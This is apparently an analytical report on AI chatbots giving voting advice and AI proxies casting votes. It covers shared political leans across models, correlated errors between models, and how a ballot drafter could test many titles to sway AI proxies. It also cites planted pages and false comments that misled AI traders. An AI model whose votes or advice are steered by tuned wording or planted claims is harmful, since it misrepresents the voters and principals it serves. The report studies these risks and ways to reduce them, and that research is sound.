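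According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80 percent. Erikson counts 15 parties in the test, so if every profile had led to its own party, these two would have come first in only about 13 percent of cases. Several others, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never appeared in the advice, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

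An average of 56 percent does not show how closely the four chatbots agreed. If each gave the same number of answers and one named the two parties 80 percent of the time, the other three would have averaged about 48 percent, and one of those three could have been close to the right figure.

The errors also went in opposite directions. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side absorbed the votes in its part of the spectrum. Such a chatbot could give a centrist voter poor advice, but on a yes/no measure that divides left from right, its errors would largely cancel in the total. The Japanese models behaved somewhat similarly, since an opinion in favour of amending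 the constitution moved them 50 to 68 points towards the LDP.

The test's main weaknesses are that it used invented profiles and took StemWijzer as its benchmark. StemWijzer's results depend on its builders' choice of questions and matching method, so a chatbot that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. But a chatbot is harder to defend if it almost never recommends a party to voters who agree with that party on everything.

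The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026, this time including Anthropic's Claude. Local parties made up 1 percent of the first choices the five chatbots gave, although such parties had won 36 percent of the vote at the previous elections (Welingelichte Kringen, *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*). The chatbots could hardly name any local parties, yet they withheld advice in only 7 percent of requests, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. Past vote shares are a crude benchmark, since people choose a local party for many reasons besides its programme, but those reasons can hardly explain a gap this wide.

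The authority suggests this happened because training text contains relatively little about local parties. This may be the most relevant of these results for ballot measures, since a county's groundwater fee, for example, is probably as obscure as most local parties. If little has been written about a subject, every company's model will have little to learn from, and the models will tend to have the same gaps.

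A third country is Denmark, where the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported in April that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice, and called them unsuitable for giving it. This is weaker evidence of a shared lean, because two chatbots can both be biased without favouring the same party.

### How one misplaced party misdirects many voters

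The profiles in the German study came from real people. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 Germans who had reported their votes in a survey after the 2025 federal election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to that person. The model then had to say which party each person should vote for. As a benchmark, Atkinson and Saproza scored how well each party $j$ fitted each voter:

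$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$ on an 11-point scale, $w_i$ is how important the issue is to the voter, and $z_{ij}$ is the party's position according to a survey of political experts. A perfect match scores zero, and the benchmark recommends the party with the highest score.

Gemini agreed with the benchmark for just under 70 percent of voters. However, it recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of all voters, compared with about 20 percent under the benchmark and 15 percent who said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent under the benchmark. The advice was still useful by the study's own measure, because it would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to them on the three issues and only about 12 percent to one further away.

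A single misjudgment could produce a lean like this, because a model that advises everyone uses the same $z_{ij}$ in the formula for all voters, even though their positions and priorities differ. Suppose that on immigration, experts place a conservative party at 7 and a far-right party at 10. Voters above 8.5 are then closer to the far-right party. If the model places the conservative party at 5 instead, the dividing line falls to 7.5, and every voter at 8 gets different advice. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the conservative CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Most of the extra AfD recommendations did go to voters whom the benchmark had matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. But heavy coverage of the AfD in the training text could have had the same effect, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

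The 15 percent figure is a poor benchmark, because people also vote on other issues, avoid parties that carry a stigma, and may not admit in a survey that they chose one. The 20 percent figure is fairer, but it relies on the experts' placements and assumes that voters want the nearest party. The study also tested only one model, so it shows how one system can misdirect many people but not whether ChatGPT or Claude would have directed the same people to the AfD.

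### From parties to ballot measures

None of these researchers varied a ballot text or tried to manipulate the answers, so their figures don't measure wording effects. A model also has more chances to go wrong when choosing among many parties than when answering a yes/no question. When Gemini departed from the benchmark, it usually picked another party in the same ideological bloc. A voter might be sent to the AfD instead of the CDU/CSU, for example, but the two parties would recommend the same vote on many ballot measures.

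Hall expects parties to publish policy pages designed for AI models to read, much as campaigns learned to write for search engines. The sponsors of a ballot measure could do the same. No official would review their pages the way California's attorney general reviews a title, and one page could influence several companies' models if they all searched the web before voting. On the groundwater fee, a well-meter company's site might be one of the few detailed sources. This is speculation, since nobody has tested a planted page on several models at once, and the Japanese results without search suggest that models often agree for reasons other than live sources.

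People in these countries could also ignore the advice. Miyazaki and Hall cite a 2025 paper in which Velez, Green and Sevi report that chatbot voting advice informs young unaligned voters but seldom sways them.

### Whether shared errors reach people's own judgments

Forecasting can also be used to look for this influence, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively a single oracle with some noise.

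That number overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same 0 or 1 for every model. Suppose two models produced unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 points, and half the events happened. The correlation between their errors would be

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast})}=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0625}=0.8$$

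even though the models shared no bias at all. Better evidence of a shared lean is that all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias towards yes in most of their models.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. A regression compared the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast on each question with how far its earlier forecast had been from the eventual outcome and from the models' forecast. The crowd moved towards the models, but almost entirely because its later forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to the truth than its earlier ones. After accounting for the outcome, the crowd moved only 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between them, which was not statistically significant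 (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The study had a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight movement away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, since the forecasters' mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. They could not have consulted the models in the comparison anyway, because the second crowd forecast came from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, and those models came out later.

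Spiro also compared people's and models' errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average bias across five topics already resembled the models' (r = 0.87), which suggests that the models learned some errors from human writing. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but that could easily be chance, given only five topics and 60 later questions.

A proxy's error can change votes without persuading anyone. Suppose 10 percent of voters consult chatbots, and a shared error shifts the chatbots' advice on a measure by 30 points. If one in five of the affected voters follows the advice, the yes share of the whole electorate moves by 0.6 points. If the same 10 percent instead delegate their votes to proxies with the same error, the yes share moves by 3 points.

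## Whether using several different models reduces the risk

A ballot title tuned to one model may have little effect on another. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, each of three models preferred a different part of the page. Changing contested terms reversed about a fifth of GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers but almost none of Claude Haiku 5.5's. If voters' proxies ran on several such models, a tuned title might change only the votes cast by one of them.

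Models also differ in which kind of wording change shifts their answers most. In the multiple-choice tests run by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest shift of the ten models when the terms changed (1.55 points on the five-point scale) and the third smallest when the premise changed (0.46). Qwen 3.6 27B shifted by only 0.51 points when the terms changed but had the largest shift when the premise changed (1.26). A drafter trying to sway both models might need a different technique for each, and a ballot title has little room for both.

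But all ten models moved in the same direction, towards the side whose terms or premises the question used, so spreading votes over several models averages the shifts rather than cancelling them. If votes were split equally among DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average shift from contested terms would be 0.77 points. That is half of DeepSeek's shift and almost five times Gemini's 0.16, so the mixture would reduce the shift for an electorate that would otherwise have used DeepSeek and increase it for one that would have used Gemini.

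*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from several model families. Rewording a choice without changing its logic raised one option's share of the answers from 4.3 to 68.8 percent. Because these figures pool the models' answers, a shift this large suggests that few of the models were unaffected.

Experiments that tune text to one model and test it on others have had mixed results. In *Model Hypnosis* (2026), wording cues usually pushed other models in the same direction as the original, especially within the same family. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), text tuned to one model transferred poorly to a second, while text tuned to the second worked well on the first.

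### How much of the drafter's gain survives

The best-of-many calculation for one model extends to several. Suppose $k$ models cast equal numbers of proxy votes. Each model's wording effects vary from title to title with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the effects of a title on any two models have correlation $r$. (In the earlier variance formula, $r$ was the correlation between two proxies' votes. Here it describes two models' reactions to the same titles.) The effect on all proxy votes together is the average of the $k$ effects, and its variance is

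$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

A drafter who tests every title on all $k$ models will pick the one with the best average. The expected gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so using $k$ models multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{k}}$$

The table applies this to the best of 100 titles, again with exact tests and a standard deviation of 3 points.

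| Equally used models | Gain if the models are independent (points) | Gain if $r$ = 0.39 (points) | Gain if $r$ = 0.56 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Four independent models would halve the drafter's gain. With a correlation of 0.39 between models, four remove only about a quarter of the gain, and adding more cannot reduce it below 4.7 points.

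Nobody has measured the correlation between models' responses to ballot wording. The figures of 0.39 and 0.56 come from two 2026 studies of AI judges, models that grade or classify text, and describe how often different judges are wrong about the same items. Two models that make many of the same mistakes on a test could still react differently to the word "fee", and two that make few of the same mistakes could react alike. The table shows how much the result depends on $r$, whose true value for ballots could lie outside this range.

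In the groundwater example, 40 percent of people vote by proxy and the measure starts with a 31 percent chance of passing. If every proxy ran on one model, the best of 100 titles would raise that chance to 84 percent. If the proxies were split equally among four models, the chance would be 73 percent with a correlation of 0.39 between models and 60 percent if the models were independent. For a drafter who values winning at $10 million, splitting the proxies among four models with a correlation of 0.39 would reduce the expected gain from $5.3 million to $4.2 million. Testing each title on four models instead of one might add $60,000 to the cost of the search.

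Using several models protects more against a drafter who tests titles on only one of the four models than against one who tests on all of them. The title chosen using one model gains 7.5 points on that model and, on average, $r$ times as much on each of the others. At a correlation of $r = 0.39$, the overall gain is 4.1 points, compared with 5.5 when the drafter tests on all four.

Using several models probably also changes which title wins. With one model, the best of 100 titles may win because of a quirk, such as a harmless-looking word that happens to shift that model's votes. Quirks average out over many models, so the winner is more likely to be a title that appeals to readers in general, including humans. Officials and opponents have a better chance of recognising that kind of slant.

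### How many independent models the real ones are worth

The earlier formula for what correlated votes are worth also gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would provide as much protection as the correlated ones in use:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The drafter's gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of models, so it is half as large with an effective number of four as with one. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.6 when $r$ is 0.39.

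That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The first five judges supplied 90 percent of the effective number, so the last four added little.

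Deciding what follows from a sentence is fairly similar to reading a ballot title. On two similar datasets, the nine model judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, which supports the idea that people reading for themselves react less uniformly than models do.

The second correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Ten judges, made from only five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had a mean error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. If ballot wording produced the same correlation,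 using three such models would reduce the gain from choosing the best of 100 titles to 6.3 points, down from 7.5.

These three models came from three companies, which might reasonably lead voters to overestimate their diversity. Across all six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's three Gemini models. A leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07.

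Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same tendency on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

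On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them. A voter could not have learned of this similarity by comparing brand names.

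*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Seven models responded to 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, and analysts' opinions. The researchers then compared the part of each model's trades that the price gap did not explain. This part was more similar between pairs of more capable models, and a measure of general ability together with a shared provider explained about half of the variation between pairs. Sharing a provider had no significant effect by itself, but with only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

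Ross and colleagues also derive a limit on diversification, which has the same form as the formula for wording effects. Averaging any number of their models would leave about half of a single model's unexplained variance, which corresponds to an $r$ of just under 0.5.

They then simulated a market over 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when the market contained more AI traders. That benefit vanished when every trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average distance between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

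Each market contained only one kind of AI trader, so this experiment didn't test a mixture. But the same comments misled all three models Ross and colleagues tried, and mixing models doesn't remove an error they share. The comments were false and told the traders what to do, which makes them more like the invented endorsements in Hall's experiment than like an accurate but slanted title. Similar reactions did no harm while the shared information was accurate, but on a ballot the shared information includes the title, which the drafter chooses.

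Weaker models share errors too. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), their errors correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.59 between different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth 1.65.

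### The dispute over monoculture

Researchers use the farming term "monoculture" when many decisions depend on one model or on models that behave alike. Whether existing models form a monoculture depends partly on how much we should expect independent models to agree.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with one change to the baseline, giving each question its own difficulty. Even independent models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so their errors will coincide. With this change, most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it turned slightly negative.

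This could mean that the models were never very alike. But the analysis has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, even those appeared unrelated. The inferred correlation between them rose as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the Helm data which explanation is right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

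The judge studies avoid part of this problem by measuring difficulty separately. Kohli measured it by disagreement among the human annotators, which explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Finer categories explained somewhat more, but left at least two thirds of the gap on every dataset. Hossain and colleagues used the small open-weight models to measure how hard each item was for the leading ones. After accounting for difficulty, the correlation between leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Both measures may miss items that are hard only for leading models, but the results suggest that shared difficulty is not the main cause.

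A ballot title that moves every model towards yes is equally useful to a drafter who wants the measure to pass, whether the models learned from the same text or the title would persuade any reader. The choice of baseline matters more for judging whether AI proxies react more uniformly than people would, which researchers would have to test by showing people the same titles.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture on philosophical grounds, mainly in hiring. Critics worry that if all employers use one algorithm, the people it rejects will be shut out of work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, and that the runner-up for one job can be first in line for the next. This defence does not apply to ballots, because a measure passes or fails once, and no later vote with a different pool of options corrects an error.

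Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of "gaming" is more relevant. If every employer uses the same algorithm, a trick that raises an applicant's score without making them a better candidate works everywhere. With several algorithms, a trick may work on only one, while real improvement raises every score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants could still game one employer's algorithm and apply there. They also suggest averaging the scores of many algorithms, which would discourage tricks, though the combined algorithm would technically still be a monoculture.

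The first answer also applies to ballots, since a drafter can target the most popular model and accept smaller effects elsewhere. The suggestion to average scores would need some adaptation, because a proxy has to cast one vote. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias may be easier to detect and correct in a single algorithm than in a mixture of many. If every proxy ran on one model, a journalist would have less work checking a suspicious ballot title, but a drafter would also have less work writing one that shifts votes.

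### Free choice and unequal shares

The simplest way to diversify is to let voters choose their own models. They would keep control of their votes and could switch away from a model that got their views wrong. But this may not produce much diversity, because roughly nine in ten American chatbot users already use ChatGPT.

If model $i$ casts a fraction $w_i$ of the proxy votes, the effective number becomes

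$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose four models have shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 0.42, compared with 0.25 for four equal shares. If the models are independent, the four are equivalent to 2.4 independent models with equal shares. With a correlation of 0.39, they are equivalent to only 1.5, compared with 1.8 if the four had equal shares. The best of 100 titles then gains 6.0 points, compared with 5.5 for equal shares.

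Testing only the model with a 60 percent share would still give the drafter 5.7 points, so the drafter would have little reason to test the other three. An official could reduce the drafter's gain by half a point by capping each model's share at 25 percent. Lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.2 would reduce the gain by about as much without changing any model's share. If the models were independent, the cap would have a larger effect, reducing the gain from 4.9 to 3.8 points.

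### Random assignment

An election authority or a proxy provider could assign each voter a model at random, which would give each model an equal share of voters regardless of its popularity. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a related proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who wants individual employers to add randomness to their screening so that the same people aren't rejected by every employer.

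Randomness at the level of the individual voter would not surprise a drafter. Among 400,000 proxies, each of four models would receive almost exactly a quarter, and the drafter could plan for the average. To create real uncertainty, the authority would have to draw the models after the ballot text was final, from a pool that included some the drafter had been unable to test. If the drafter had tested titles on four other models, the expected effect on an untested one would be

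$$E_{100}\cdot\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/4}}$$

where $E_{100}$ is the 7.5 points expected from the best of 100 titles on one model. With a correlation of 0.39, this is 4.0 points, compared with 5.5 if the tested models cast the votes. With independent models, it would be zero.

Withholding a model until the election prevents drafters from testing it, but also prevents voters, journalists and opponents of a measure from doing so. Random assignment may also give a voter a worse model than the one they would have picked.

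### Several models inside each proxy

Each proxy could run several models instead of one and vote with the majority. The evidence from software is encouraging but limited. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in one study, majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent, and the result depended mainly on which models the researchers combined.

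Having each proxy take the majority vote of several models can protect against ballot wording effects better or worse than dividing voters among the same models. Suppose a title changes 6 percent of model A's votes from no to yes and doesn't affect models B and C. If each model serves a third of the voters, the yes share rises by 2 points. If every proxy instead runs all three models and follows the majority, A's changed vote matters only for voters on whom B and C disagree. The yes share then rises by 1.2 points if B and C disagree on a fifth of the voters for whom A's vote changed, and by 3 points if they disagree on half.

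The panel is therefore safer only if B and C disagree on fewer than a third of those principals. They may well disagree on more, because a title is most likely to change A's vote for principals whose profiles don't clearly indicate how they would vote, and those cases are hard for B and C too.

Taking the majority vote of several models can also amplify a wording effect that all the models share. If a ballot title raises each of three models' chance of voting yes for a principal from 50 to 55 percent, and their votes are otherwise independent, the chance of a majority yes rises from 50 to 57.5 percent. Running three models in every proxy might represent individual voters more accurately and still let the drafter's wording shift the overall vote more.

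### Choosing models that behave differently

All of these arrangements work better if the models react differently to the same text, and the company name seems to be a poor guide to this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second model checked the first one's conclusions. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, although the researchers had expected a checker from another family to share fewer errors with the original judge. Replacing the judge raised accuracy most, by 10 points, where the two models' errors were least similar, and by only 3 points where they were most similar. The study compared six arrangements and two judges, so the pattern could be partly luck.

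Retraining a model from a different random starting point does little to reduce the risk. When Hossain and colleagues added a second version of a judge that differed only in its starting point, the effective number rose by 0.11.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to find differences between models without access to their internals. They borrow the idea from ecology that redundancy protects a system only if species that do the same job respond differently to the same disturbance. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers were when compressed together rather than separately. The reduction in size, adjusted for how often each character appeared, shows how far the two models share patterns of writing.

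The measure predicted shared failures on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models with the least similar writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar writing. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference. But the average correlation with shared failure was only −0.22 once the researchers had accounted for meaning and ability, so a provider could use the measure to narrow down a list of models but not to estimate $r$. To estimate $r$, the provider would have to give each model many pairs of ballot titles and see whether the models' votes moved together.

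Giving each model a different set of news sources might also help. The Japanese results suggested that models from several companies could lean the same way because they had learned from or searched the same websites. Using different sources would reduce this shared lean, but it would also leave some voters with worse information than others, and every proxy would still read the same ballot title.

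### What diversity costs in accuracy

The models with the most independent errors are often the weaker ones. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised Hossain and colleagues' effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. On one dataset, the majority of the eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder dataset, the larger group was right more often, 71.3 percent of the time compared with 68.0 percent.

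A large group can also do worse than its best member. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so voting could not recover the correct answers the other models gave.

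Some less accurate models are still worth including in a panel. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a program that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models' predictions. A model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost no correlation with its accuracy.

This is less reassuring when each voter has only one model. In a panel, stronger members can outvote a weak one, but a voter whose proxy runs on the weak model gets that model's vote. The average judge in Hossain and colleagues' mixed group was right 78 percent of the time on the first dataset, compared with 92 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok. If proxies differed as much in how faithfully they represented their voters, spreading 400,000 voters over the mixed group instead of those three models would leave an extra 56,000 people misrepresented.

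Those errors might largely cancel in the total, leaving the result closer to what the electorate wanted than if a drafter had shifted the vote by several points. A voter could reasonably object to accepting a worse proxy to protect everyone else. The objection is stronger when the measure is lopsided, because individual voters then lose their say to the errors while the protection achieves almost nothing.

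### Training models not to fail together

Developers could also try to train models that fail together less often, without making each model worse. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when this is possible in theory. Their goal is to train several accurate models that sort inputs into two classes and rarely all misclassify the same input.

If one training run has a probability $q$ of getting a particular input wrong, then $t$ models trained on separate datasets will all get it wrong with probability

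$$q^t$$

If $q$ is 0.3, three such models would all fail 2.7 percent of the time. Separate datasets are expensive, so Cohen and colleagues ask whether one dataset can be used for every model.

Whether using several models reduces the risk depends on why a model fails. Training involves random choices, and if those caused the error, another run on the same data may get the input right. For learning methods with a certain kind of stability, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint failure shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows. But if the data contain nothing about a rare kind of case, every model trained on them will have the same gap. In the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to $\gamma$ then requires a dataset whose size grows in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$.

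A groundwater fee is probably a rare case of this sort, so extra training runs would only produce more models with the same gap. The developer would have to find new material, such as records of past water measures and how different groups of voters responded to them.

The theorems' guarantees are also weaker than a ballot would require. They assume that each input has a correct label, and they limit the chance that every model fails, but a drafter may need to move only two models out of four. Their probabilities apply to an input fixed before training, whereas a drafter writes the title after the models exist and can keep trying titles until the models fail together on one.

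## Whether fitting each proxy to its own voter reduces the risk

A developer can also keep every proxy on the same model and give each one more information about its voter. Nobody then has to accept a weaker model for the sake of diversity, and most voters would want a well-informed proxy anyway. The extra information reduces the drafter's influence if it makes votes depend less on the wording, or if it makes some proxies react to a title in the opposite way from others.

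### The part of a reaction that survives

The earlier split of a push into a common and an individual component also works for the resulting change in a proxy's vote. If a new title changes proxy $i$'s probability of voting yes by $\Delta_i$, then

$$\Delta_i = C + D_i$$

where $C$ is the average change across the kinds of voters who use the model and $D_i$ is the rest. If the individual components are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has a standard deviation of 2 points among 100 proxies and 0.04 points among 240,000. In a large electorate, the yes share therefore changes by almost exactly $C$.

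Differences in how proxies react to wording don't by themselves reduce the risk of a mass vote shift. A ballot title that makes half the proxies 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes and doesn't affect the rest shifts the expected yes share by 5 points, as much as a title that makes every proxy 5 points more likely to vote yes.

For the same reason, fitting each of a million proxies on one model to its own voter protects the result only if it shrinks the common component of their reactions. Suppose this component varies from title to title with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a drafter who picks the best of 100 titles gains 7.5 points. More detailed profiles then add individual reactions with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The correlation between two proxies' reactions falls from 1 to 0.25, and by the formula for the effective number of models, the million proxies are now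 equivalent to four independent ones. But each proxy also reacts twice as strongly as before, so the drafter still gains 7.5 points.

### Where the flipped votes come from

In the groundwater example, one AI model casts 240,000 votes. Suppose half of the voters have profiles that include relevant views on farming, water or fees, and the other half have profiles with no relevant views. Under a neutral title, each half splits evenly between yes and no. In the toy model, the leans have a spread of 1 in the first half and 0.25 in the second, where the proxies cluster near the AI model's default. A slanted title then shifts each lean by 0.1 towards yes.

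The yes share rises by 4.0 points in the informative half and by 15.5 points in the silent half. About four fifths of the flipped votes therefore come from people whose proxies had no relevant information about them. The table compares this case with three kinds of customisation.

| Situation | Votes gained from informative profiles | Votes gained from silent profiles | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
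| No further customisation | 4,779 | 18,651 | 23,430 |
| Informative profiles have twice the spread | 2,393 | 18,651 | 21,044 |
| A third of informative profiles react the opposite way | 1,593 | 18,651 | 20,244 |
| Half of the silent profiles become informative | 7,169 | 9,325 | 16,494 |

Improving the already good profiles removes at most 14 percent of the drafter's gain here, while filling in half of the silent ones removes 30 percent. Both figures assume that the model's default is close to an even split, because the votes of the silent half would hardly shift if it were not.

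### Short descriptions

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of customised proxies. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 voted in place of 180 university students in Zurich, who had each chosen five of 24 city projects. Each student's profile described their district, the kinds of project they liked and how much they cared about cost. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of projects both student and proxy chose by the number either chose. Adding profiles raised the average overlap from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for LLaMA-2. Choosing at random would give about 0.13, and 0.30 corresponds to a little over two projects in common out of five.

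The profiles also weakened a bias that the proxies shared. Without profiles, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because of a stereotype about what students want. Adding them made its votes more varied and closer to the students' own, but it then followed the profiles too closely. The students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave these projects an even larger share. A profile that weighs heavily in the vote can therefore make a proxy more sensitive to some words, which a drafter could exploit by putting a district's name in the title.

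In a separate test, Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the projects, and LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with the original. The shift was visible only in the totals, because each simulated voter still gave a convincing reason for its choices. A principal who checked only their own proxy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Principles and interviews

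A voter can also explain their principles to a model and answer its questions. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Hall and two colleagues tried this with thirty Stanford undergraduates. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing how their votes would be used. In class, each student then taught an agent their views, and the software copied what the agent had learned into its instructions. All thirty agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so they differed only in what they had learned.

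The agents matched 62 percent of the students' votes. Free Systems compares this with the 50 percent expected from coin flips, which is a low standard. If most students voted the same way on most proposals, an agent that always voted with the majority could have done as well.

Two agents matched all ten votes. One agent's student had asked Claude to list the questions she was likely to find hardest, and the other's had asked it to argue with his answers. If every agent had a 62 percent chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur about 3 percent of the time. These two agents were probably better than average, but two cases are too few to show that either technique caused the perfect scores.

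Another student answered only five questions but gave a rule for each, with its exceptions. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not general environmental, social and governance questions. Rules like this seem the most promising protection against slanted wording, provided they depend on what a measure does. For example, an instruction to reject any charge above a certain amount applies whether the title uses the word "fee" or "contribution". Hall's agent with a detailed voting policy resisted most rewordings, though it still accepted a false claim of investor support.

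The strength of a view matters too. In a second session, the agents traded votes for tokens in a mock legislature, and one student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected she had told it what she believed but not how firmly. In the toy model, this would mean the agent had the sign of her lean but not its size.

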